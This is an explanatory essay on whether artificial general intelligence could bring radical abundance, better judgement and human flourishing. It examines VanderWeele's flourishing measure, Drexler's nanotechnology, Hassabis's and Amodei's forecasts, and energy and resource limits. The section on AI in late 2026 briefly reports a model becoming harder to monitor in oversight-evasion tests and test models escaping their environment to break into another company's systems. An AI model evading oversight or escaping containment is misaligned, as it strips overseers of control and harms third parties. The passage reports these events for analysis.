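# How artificial general intelligence could affect human decisions and human flourishing, and the idea of "radical abundance"

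## What radical abundance, flourishing and better judgement mean

Radical abundance is a condition in which most material goods and many services cost so little that scarcity no longer limits ordinary lives. Some AI company heads, economists and philosophers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, could bring this about. They add that AGI could also help people make better judgements and decisions, for example by advising doctors, voters or governments. Critics reply that these proponents say too little about who would receive the gains and who would stay in control. Others accept that abundance could come but doubt that it would make people's lives go well.

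### Artificial general intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Mark Gubrud. He used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Some writers have since defined AGI by its economic effect and others by its mental ability.

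OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this among many definitions. It also cites press reports of a much cruder test in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which counts OpenAI as having reached AGI once it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys have often asked about occupations instead, defining "high-level machine intelligence" as systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

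Burnell and colleagues assess AI by mental ability, using eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They also include problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several faculties at once. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. An earlier attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compared AI systems with a well-educated adult. It scored two models that are now old, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and found long-term memory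 among the worst gaps.

The cognitive definition of AGI is better suited to testing claims about abundance, because defining AGI by profits or work done assumes part of what the optimists need to show, that mental ability turns into output. Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. A machine could beat nearly everyone on all ten faculties and still pursue aims that its developers and users never intended. Making a system pursue the aims they do intend is the problem of alignment, and the definition of AGI does not require that problem to be solved.

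### Radical abundance

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes an essay in which Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, writes of a point where resources no longer limit human progress. Abundance in this sense requires goods to be cheap relative to what people have to spend. A high national income is not enough, because an economy could grow tenfold and leave most people no better off. If the price of everything a household buys falls by 90% while its income falls by 95%, the household can buy only half as much as before (0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5), even though the economy's factories may be producing more than ever.

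Some things would stay expensive in any case. Positional goods, which are valued for their rank or exclusivity, are scarce by nature. However many houses machines build, only a few can have the best view in town. Production may also be limited by a bottleneck, an input or task that holds back total output however plentiful everything else becomes. Land and energy could be bottlenecks, as could the time it takes to see whether a new drug harms patients.

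### Flourishing

The idea that a good life is more than a pleasant one goes back at least to Aristotle, who tied happiness to acting virtuously over a whole lifetime. In present-day research, the most useful definition for judging abundance comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017). He describes flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, and argues that any account of it would include at least five domains. He chose these domains because people value each as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants it. He includes a sixth domain, financial and material stability, as a means, because the other five may not last without it.

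VanderWeele proposed two survey questions for each domain. *Flourishing as a Pathway to Well-Being in Obesity Care* reprints a version of them, answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What the two questions ask about | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy one usually feels | End |
| Mental and physical health | One's physical health; one's mental health | End |
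| Meaning and purpose | Whether one's activities feel worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose | End |
| Character and virtue | Doing good even when it is hard; giving up happiness now for more later | End |
| Close social relationships | Contentment with friends and relationships; whether they are as satisfying as one would like | End |
| Financial and material stability | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing | Means |

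Income therefore appears only at the bottom of the table. VanderWeele complains that economists often study effects on income or consumption alone, as if these were what people ultimately care about. He also distinguishes flourishing from two kinds of happiness that surveys measure: momentary or habitual good feeling, and life satisfaction (how a person judges their life as a whole). He considers life satisfaction a fair summary of psychological wellbeing. But a person can be satisfied and also depraved, friendless or wholly dependent on narcotics, and few would say that such a person flourishes.

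The measure is rough, as VanderWeele admits. He weights all the scores equally, although money probably matters more to someone below the poverty line than to someone well above it. The twelve questions give a total from 0 to 120, and a society that gained ten points on financial security while losing a combined ten on friendship and sense of purpose would have the same total as before. Anyone using the measure to judge an age of radical abundance would have to look at each domain separately.

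Other researchers list different components of flourishing. The psychologist Martin Seligman's model, which *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* presents alongside VanderWeele's, includes accomplishment, which might be harder to find when machines do everything better. VanderWeele has since widened his definition to include good "contexts in which that person lives", as quoted in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*. By this definition, a comfortable person in a badly governed society falls short of flourishing, even if their personal scores are high.

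### Better judgement

"Better judgement" has no comparable standard definition, and the test depends on the decision. A forecast is better when it is closer to what happens, and a diagnosis is better when it identifies the patient's disease. Choices about careers, marriages or laws have no correct answer to check against, but one can ask whether they serve the aims of the people making them and whether those people still endorse them once they know more. For a group decision, one can also ask whether the members who disagreed accept the result as fair.

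Judgement is part of flourishing as well as a route to it. Prudence, or practical wisdom, is the first of the four classical virtues that VanderWeele places under character. An AI adviser could improve people's decisions while their own ability to decide declines, which is called deskilling. Delegation differs from taking advice because people let an AI system make the decision, but keep the right to set its limits and take the decision back. Advice and delegation can both leave human agency intact, but neither is sure to. Agency here means people's ability to form their own aims, choose, and have their choices take effect.

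Burnell and colleagues find that existing benchmarks cover metacognition and social cognition poorly. An adviser needs metacognition to know when it is likely to be wrong, and social cognition to understand the person asking.

### The optimistic argument in six steps

Put together, the case for AGI as a source of plenty and good judgement runs as follows.

1. AGI raises output and speeds up discovery. This is mainly a technical claim, about what the systems can do and how fast laboratories and factories can put their ideas to use.
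2. Goods and services become cheap. Here the claim is economic: costs must fall, competition must pass the savings on to buyers, and no bottleneck may swallow them.
3. People gain access to what has become cheap. Wages may do part of this work, but if machines replace most labour the step becomes political, a matter of ownership, taxes, transfers and public services.
4. Access makes lives go better. Engineers, economists and legislators cannot settle this one, which belongs to psychology and ethics.
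5. AI advice improves people's choices. The accuracy of the advice is a technical matter; whether people know when to follow it is a psychological one.
6. People stay in control throughout. This needs alignment, which is technical, and institutions that hold whoever runs the machines to account, which is politics.

Steps 2 to 4 each depend on the step before. Advice (step 5) doesn't depend on these steps, since good advice would be useful in a poor world too. All the other steps depend on control (step 6), because people who have lost it keep their abundance only as long as someone or something else allows.

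Even if each of the six steps is plausible, all six together may be unlikely. If each has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all six succeed is about 26% (0.8⁶). An optimist could fairly reply that most of the steps could partly succeed. It would still be very good if the price of medicine fell by half as much as hoped, or if a cure reached most patients but not all. Loss of control is the exception, because people who lost control might be unable to regain it.

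### Types of optimistic scenario

Writers who accept most of this argument still picture very different futures, and the differences come down to what each picture must assume.

In the simplest scenario, AI cures diseases, makes clean energy cheap and leaves people to live much as they do now, only richer and with less work. Heads of AI companies describe this version most often. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presents his account as what might happen if everything goes right and calls its details guesses. In its simple form, the scenario takes access and control for granted. It also assumes, implausibly, that a technology able to cure most cancers would leave the rest of society roughly as it was.

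A more detailed version holds that abundance would bring peace. When total wealth is growing enormously, fighting for a larger share isn't worth the risk, and AI agents could make it easy to find partners, negotiate and enforce deals. This requires that people's desire for more wealth weakens as they grow rich, that defence is cheaper than attack, and that nobody gains a decisive lead before the rules are in place. People would still compete for status, because growth doesn't create more top positions.

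In pluralist scenarios, each community is free to live by its own idea of the good, and anyone has the right to leave. The main weakness is that enforcing this right requires an authority able to protect it against very powerful actors, and everyone remains subject to that authority wherever they go.

Other writers think it is too early to decide what the ideal future is, since people in the past were confident in moral views that now look monstrous. They would aim for a safe intermediate state in which people can go on thinking and change course. This position assumes that delay does less harm than error, and that the institutions keeping the future open will not become a permanent regime. Cave (2026), who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, comes close to this view in *Principles for a New Utopianism*. Cave argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and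 proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", focused on the conditions for flourishing.

The last type gives up some or all human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on those wishes where they agree. The proposal depends on whether the AI could extrapolate those wishes without distorting them, and on whether anyone could check. Other writers imagine humanity bargaining with more powerful AI systems for a limited but ample share of the world's resources, which assumes that humans would have something to bargain with.

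Nearly all of these pictures are vague about how we would get from the present to the future they describe. One workshop organiser, in *Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes*, thought the best plan on offer was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". That verdict is harsh, but it identifies the right problem, because even if property rights hold, they protect only people who own something.

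### The two main objections

The gains may not be shared. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that human labour would become worthless soon after AGI, which would leave people who live on wages dependent on what governments or the owners of machines chose to give them.

People may also lose control to AI systems with aims of their own, or to a few people who command those systems. They could also lose it through gradual disempowerment, in which human influence slowly declines as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. A population whose work nobody needs would have little leverage to regain its influence or its share of the abundance.

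### AI in late 2026

The companies building AGI now disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Two weeks later, Google DeepMind described AGI as close but still to come when it launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the subject. Its themes range from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute describes its essays as conversation starters, not Google's official view. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and DeepMind's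 researchers define it by the full range of human cognition.

What the systems can do matters more than the label. Astra operates software directly. It can lay out a circuit board, build a three-dimensional city scene and fill in a draft tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. This is evidence for step 1, at least for work done on a computer. The findings on control are more worrying. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. In July the company had disclosed that models under test had escaped their enclosed environment and broken into the systems of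 Hugging Face, another AI company.

### How ten cases bear on the argument

This section tests the six steps against ten cases. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade is about the speed of discovery. Economic models trace how full automation, in which machines can do every task at least as cheaply as people, would affect output, prices and wages. The essay "Capital in the 22nd Century" and the dispute around it are about who would own that output, and a range of policy proposals address how to share it. Research on lives without the need to work helps assess whether access to plenty is enough, which is in question because VanderWeele names work among the four main pathways to flourishing. Experiments with forecasters and doctors test AI advice to individuals, and the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a divided group can accept, tests it for groups. A public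 dispute in November 2026 over handing decisions to AI and studies of how people could gradually lose influence are both relevant to control. The oldest case is about cheap goods and comes from nanotechnology, where the phrase "radical abundance" was used before it was applied to AGI.

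## Radical abundance from Drexler's nanotechnology to Hassabis's AGI

The engineer K. Eric Drexler titled his 2013 book "Radical Abundance" and expected that abundance to come from a single new way of making things, nanotechnology. Demis Hassabis uses the phrase for what AGI could bring. Both expect physical goods to become very cheap, but Hassabis relies on machines that might discover better energy sources, drugs and materials. Chemists have argued over Drexler's forecast for decades.

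### Atomically precise manufacturing

In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler (2013) proposed atomically precise manufacturing, in which each atom of a product ends up where the design specifies. In ordinary chemistry, molecules are mixed and random thermal motion brings them together. Drexler would instead use tiny machines to hold and guide the molecules.

1. Simple molecules enter as raw material, and binding sites shaped to fit them pick out the kind needed.
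2. A device a few billionths of a metre across carries each molecule to the workpiece and presses its reactive end against a chosen spot. A bond forms there and nowhere else, because the device keeps the molecule away from every other spot.
3. Larger machines join the finished blocks into bigger blocks, and still larger machines join those. If each stage doubles the length, thirty stages are enough to get from a nanometre to about a metre (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion).

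Publishers Weekly's review of *Radical Abundance* quotes the book's description of "a kind of printer that builds objects out of patterns of atoms". Drexler argues that this process could be fast enough to print a car, because small machines repeat their movements very quickly. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many strokes per second, so a large bank of such arms could process its own weight of material in a reasonable time.

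Drexler expected low costs for several reasons. The products would consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* explains that these would replace scarcer materials. Precise structures would be stronger for their weight, so each product would need less material. The factories could also make the parts for more factories, which would make equipment cheaper. The remaining costs would be mainly energy, raw materials and design, and a design costs nothing to copy. Drexler imagined solar arrays that cost no more than cardboard. He also saw a danger in cheap production. Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* reports the risk of an arms race if accurate weapons could be made for a fraction of today's cost.

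### The dispute with Richard Smalley

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he raised two objections to the "assemblers" of Drexler's earlier books. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms around the place where the bond forms, and a machine that controlled them all would need more fingers than there is room for. The second, sticky fingers, was that an atom that bonds to the manipulator may not come off.

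Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and living cells already do something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, joins amino acids in an order set by genetic instructions. In their 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water, since pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the desired way. Drexler answered that reactions in a vacuum were well known and that mechanical positioning would steer them.

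Smalley's argument about fingers addressed a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was better, because a general-purpose factory needs a large set of reliable reactions and Drexler's evidence for them was mostly calculations. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly found no way to reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates and speeds such systems could achieve, and recommended experiments to find out.

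Experimenters have since built some of the pieces. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a molecular machine that moves along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in sequence. It took hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms many bonds a second. Other researchers fold DNA into precise shapes containing millions of atoms, or design proteins that do not occur in nature. Nobody has built a factory that turns simple molecules into everyday products by positioning them. Such a factory does not seem to violate the laws of physics, but thirteen years after the book appeared, this approach has not made any goods cheaper.

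Protein design connects Drexler's work with Hassabis's. In his first paper on molecular machinery, in 1981, Drexler suggested designing proteins as a first step towards building it. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI.

### Hassabis's scenario

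Hassabis's argument starts from what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions open the way to solving many others. He told WIRED in June 2025 that AGI could solve such problems by curing terrible diseases, lengthening healthy lives and finding new energy sources (reported in Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*).

Hassabis went into most detail about energy in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). He said that if AI helps to bring about nuclear fusion, much better batteries and superconductors, which carry current without loss, energy would be clean and cost "basically zero". It would then be affordable to desalinate seawater, which would end water shortages, and to split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rockets would make it possible to mine asteroids, although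 he acknowledged that the infrastructure would take decades to build.

Hassabis's predicted dates have changed. In the WIRED interview he expected people to begin travelling to the stars in 2030. By February 2026 he put a "new golden era of discovery" ten to fifteen years away, with new materials leading to fusion or better solar power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). He has not lowered his estimate of the scale of the change. An account of his June 2026 talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

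Hassabis's forecast is harder to refute than Drexler's because it does not depend on any one invention. If fusion fails, solar power may be enough. This also makes it harder to assess, because Hassabis describes what the discoveries would do and leaves it to a future AGI to find out how.

It is also doubtful that new energy sources would make energy free. Fuel is already a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, and most of the money goes into building the plant. Fusion would have the same problem unless reactors became cheap to build, which would take something like Drexler's factories or machines that could replace construction workers. Cheap energy would make new things possible, but it would not make everything cheap by itself, because energy is only one cost among many. Americans spend about 6% of national income on energy, which is what free energy would save them directly. Energy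 is a larger share of the cost of desalinated water, often between a third and a half. If the share is 40%, water that now costs a dollar per cubic metre would still cost 60 cents with free energy, to pay for membranes, pipes and labour.

### AlphaFold and the wait for a drug

Hassabis offers AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that the approach works. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single structure in the laboratory could take years. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. According to Lichtenberg, AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million structures, and over three million researchers use them.

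This is evidence for step 1 of the optimistic argument, that AI speeds up discovery. But protein folding suited AI unusually well. Biologists had spent decades collecting known structures in a public database that the system could learn from, and a regular blind competition measured the accuracy of each prediction. Fusion engineers have no comparable collection of working reactors to learn from. Hassabis made a related point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said AI has advanced fastest in coding and mathematics partly because the results are easy to check, whereas a new chemical compound may have to be tested by experiment, which takes longer.

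Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent Alphabet in 2021, shows how far a predicted structure is from a treatment. A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing what the protein does. AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, and Isomorphic's newer system also estimates how tightly a drug would bind. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports the company's own test results. In the hardest cases, those least like the training data, the new system placed the drug molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. Its lead was smaller on more familiar molecules. The system can also find pockets that are hidden when a protein is examined on its own.

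Hassabis told Fortune that simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", but new drugs must also go through trials and review before they reach patients. If design and laboratory work took four years and trials and review took another eight, making the first stage a thousand times faster would still leave a wait of about eight years.

The company has not yet reached those trials. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, and in early 2026 he hoped for the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment and positive preclinical results (from before any tests in people) for its own cancer and immunology programmes and its work with partners. It said its first programmes were still moving towards clinical trials, but it published no data, did not name the drug it would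 test first and gave no date for the first human dose. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, counts this investment and the $2.1 billion that the company raised in May as the two largest in biotechnology this year. Investors are clearly confident, but AI was supposed to change how the drug industry works, and a delay of a year or more in starting trials is ordinary in that industry.

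### "If everything goes well"

"If everything goes well", Hassabis told WIRED, "then we should be in an era of radical abundance". His interview with Perrigo shows what that would require. Societies would have to keep the technology from people who want to do harm with it while giving it to those who want to cure diseases. Developers would have to keep control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves, which he calls "an extremely difficult challenge". Countries and companies would need to agree on international standards, and he said the lack of them keeps him awake at night.

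Fair distribution is another part of the condition. In 2022 Hassabis told the same interviewer that radical abundance should leave less room for inequality. By 2025 he was asking, "can we distribute the productivity gains fairly and widely around the world?" Perrigo suggested that sharing the wealth would take a political revolution and asked how he thought it would happen. Hassabis admitted that he had not spent much time on the matter, though he probably should, and went on to describe cheap energy. Perrigo replied that this did not address inequality, since someone would still own the asteroid mines. At Davos Hassabis said that new wealth should be shared more fairly, but added, "I don't know if we have the right institutions to do that".

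These are candid answers, and they leave step 3, in which people gain access to what has become cheap, almost entirely to others.

### Would abundance make people less selfish?

WIRED published its interview under the headline "Google DeepMind's CEO Thinks AI Will Make Humans Less Selfish". The claim rests on the idea that contests over limited resources are zero-sum, where one side can gain only what another loses. Hassabis told Perrigo that this is a major source of conflict and inequality, though not the only one. If abundance ended the contest for resources, people would have less reason to fight or hoard. He accepted that they would probably still want power, and left that problem to politics.

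People might behave better because they are under less pressure, or because they have come to care more about others. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017) reports a field experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers delivered envelopes, some with cash visible inside, to the wrong homes in a Dutch city and recorded which households passed them on to the addressee. Rich households did so more often than poor ones, but after accounting for the financial pressure on poor households, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. Easing that pressure may therefore improve behaviour, which is much of what Hassabis's argument requires. However, the experiment gives no reason to expect people's character to change, and those who are already rich have little financial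 pressure to relieve.

Studies of armed conflict suggest that the risk of violence depends on the source of wealth as well as the amount. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared violence across Colombian districts as world prices changed. When the price of coffee fell, violence rose in the districts that grew it, because coffee takes many workers and falling wages made joining an armed group more attractive. In the oil districts, violence increased when the price rose, because there was more to seize and few local people earned a living from oil. The output of an automated economy would resemble oil more than coffee, since it would come from costly equipment with few workers. Abundance could well end quarrels over water but start worse ones over who controls the machines. Some contests, such as those over territory or positional goods, would remain zero-sum.

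### Ten billion people with an American's energy

American energy use gives a rough idea of what Hassabis's kind of abundance would require. The United States uses about 99 exajoules (99 billion billion joules) of energy a year and has about 340 million people, which works out to some 290 billion joules per person. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is a constant 9.2 kilowatts per person, enough to run about nine small electric heaters day and night. The figure covers all uses of energy, including heating, transport and factories.

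For ten billion people, the total would be 92 terawatts, or 92 trillion watts. The world now uses about 600 exajoules a year, which is 19 terawatts. Supply would have to grow nearly fivefold, and most of the present system would also need replacing because it relies on fossil fuels.

Sunlight could provide this much. A solar farm in a sunny region yields about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so 92 terawatts would take about 9.2 million square kilometres. That is nearly the area of the United States, or 6% of the world's land. The real requirement could be about half as large, because electric motors and heat pumps waste much less energy than engines and boilers. With cheap enough panels and storage, this would be a huge but physically possible building project.

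Fusion would need far less land, but it would release heat that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface. Spread over the whole planet, 92 terawatts comes to a tolerable 0.18 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air has a warming effect of a little over 2 watts per square metre. If energy use then grew another tenfold, the heat alone would come to 1.8 watts per square metre and would warm the planet almost as much as that carbon dioxide does now.

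The American standard is only one possible target. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins et al., 2020) estimated that ten billion people could have good housing, health care, schooling, food and transport on about half a kilowatt each, or 5 terawatts in all, if everyone used the most efficient technology available and nobody used much more than they needed. This figure counts energy as delivered to users, so it is not strictly comparable with the 92 terawatts, but that difference in measurement is far too small to explain the gap. Ending deprivation would take much less energy than giving everyone an American standard of living, and it may not require AGI.

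### What would stay scarce

Energy and clever design can replace many scarce things but not all of them, and most goods contain some of each kind.

| Good | What could become cheap | What would stay limited |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh water | Desalination and pumping | Healthy rivers and wetlands |
| Housing | Materials and construction | Sites where people want to live |
| Food | Fertiliser, indoor crops, protein grown in tanks | Farmland, wild fish |
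| Metals | Recycling, extraction from poor ores | Land undisturbed by mining |
| Medicines | Design and manufacture | Time needed to test them in people |
| Software and advice | Nearly everything, since copies cost little | Users' time and attention |

Land is the clearest case, as Perrigo pointed out to Hassabis. Cheap construction would not lower the price of a site in central London, and might raise it. If food, clothes and furniture became nearly free, households could use most of their income to bid against one another for land.

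Materials are less of an obstacle than they seem, because people can substitute one for another. Drexler's plan to build with carbon is an extreme example. Cheap energy would also make it worthwhile to extract metal from poorer ores, although miners would have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal.

The living world has no such substitutes, and ecological economists base their main objection on this. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write from the standpoint of post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth as a goal and aim for wellbeing within ecological limits. They point out that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", proposed safe limits on pressures such as climate change and the loss of species. Economic activity remains closely tied to the use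 of energy and materials. They argue that efficiency alone will not change this because of the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of keeping the savings. If AGI halved the resources needed for each product while output grew tenfold, total resource use would be five times as high.

A defender of abundance can reply that the damage depends on what grows. A tenfold increase in medicines or mathematics would do little harm to forests, and protein grown in tanks could free some of the vast area of land now used for livestock. Some economies have also grown while polluting less. Britain's is more than 70% larger than in 1990, while greenhouse gas emissions on its territory have fallen by about half. The fall is smaller when one counts the emissions from making the goods Britain imports, and greenhouse gases are only one of the pressures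 on nature. No country has tried to cut pollution while growing as fast as some forecasters expect with AGI.

O'Neill and colleagues also propose capping total resource use, a remedy that optimists could accept. Under a cap, greater efficiency gives people more goods without more damage, because resource use cannot rebound. Cheap clean energy would make a strict cap easier to live with. But the cap would be hard to enforce, since the owners of the machines would gain most from breaking it, and in an automated economy they could be far more powerful than any industry that governments regulate now.

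## Amodei's case for a century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further than Hassabis by trying to estimate how fast AI's discoveries would come and what would hold them back. He worked in biology and neuroscience before moving into AI. His boldest forecast, in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

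### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei prefers this term to AGI, which he finds imprecise, and he sets a much higher bar than the human median that Burnell and colleagues use:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can do whatever a person can do remotely through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
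- It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
- The copies can work separately or together.

In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected it within a year or two if AI kept improving at the same rate. By his account, the decade of rapid progress had not yet begun.

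### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei considers what powerful AI would achieve by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra benefit from adding one more of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He rejects the view that powerful AI would improve itself and transform the world within days, and also the view that it would add very little because progress depends on real-world data and on society. He lists five limits on how much intelligence can help.

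- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would have the same problem.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000).
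- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back inventions that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. Only the laws of physics are absolute, though, and he expects the other limits to matter less as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI could design laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help build a better particle accelerator.

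Economists have formal models of such bottlenecks, but Amodei's informal version is useful because anyone can apply it to one field at a time. Some problems turn out to need something other than intelligence. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives the American healthcare system as an example. People have had creative ideas for improving it for decades, but political will is missing.

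### From ten times the discoveries to a century of progress

Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field because they think it can analyse data but not produce better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods.

1. A few discoveries drive most progress in biology. Many are ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He guesses that about one arrives each year and that together they account for more than half of all progress.
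2. Many more talented researchers would make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have, or from small projects that few people thought promising.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once.
4. Ten times the usual rate, kept up for 5 to 10 years, gives 50 to 100 years of progress.

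Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one year. More copies of an AI can pursue more lines of research at once, but when one experiment depends on the result of another, they still have to wait for that result.

The second step matters most, and the evidence for it is weak. Some researchers may make several discoveries because the first one brings them money, staff and equipment. CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, is ambiguous too. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences behind it in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years. A cleverer biologist might have seen the use sooner, but part of the delay was due to missing data. Biologists could not recognise the sequences as part of an immune system until they had enough virus genomes to compare them with.

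The estimate also assumes that the rest of medicine keeps up with the key discoveries. Suppose these discoveries take half the total time, and work that AI cannot speed up takes the other half. Making the discoveries ten times as fast would then make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). Amodei argues that nearly everything else follows from the discoveries, and that AI would speed up the other work too.

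The hardest work to speed up is testing drugs in people. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they help at all. He is right that weak effects require larger trials. A trial needs about 400 patients per group to reliably detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations), but only about 25 to detect one four times as large. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But small trials miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works.

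Amodei expects medicine in the compressed century to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95%, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he has no rigorous method for this list, and some of it goes beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. Another hundred years at that pace would cut them by 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. His lifespan figure extends the twentieth-century rise from about 40 to 75 years. As he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, whereas another doubling would require slowing ageing.

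### Where his confidence falls

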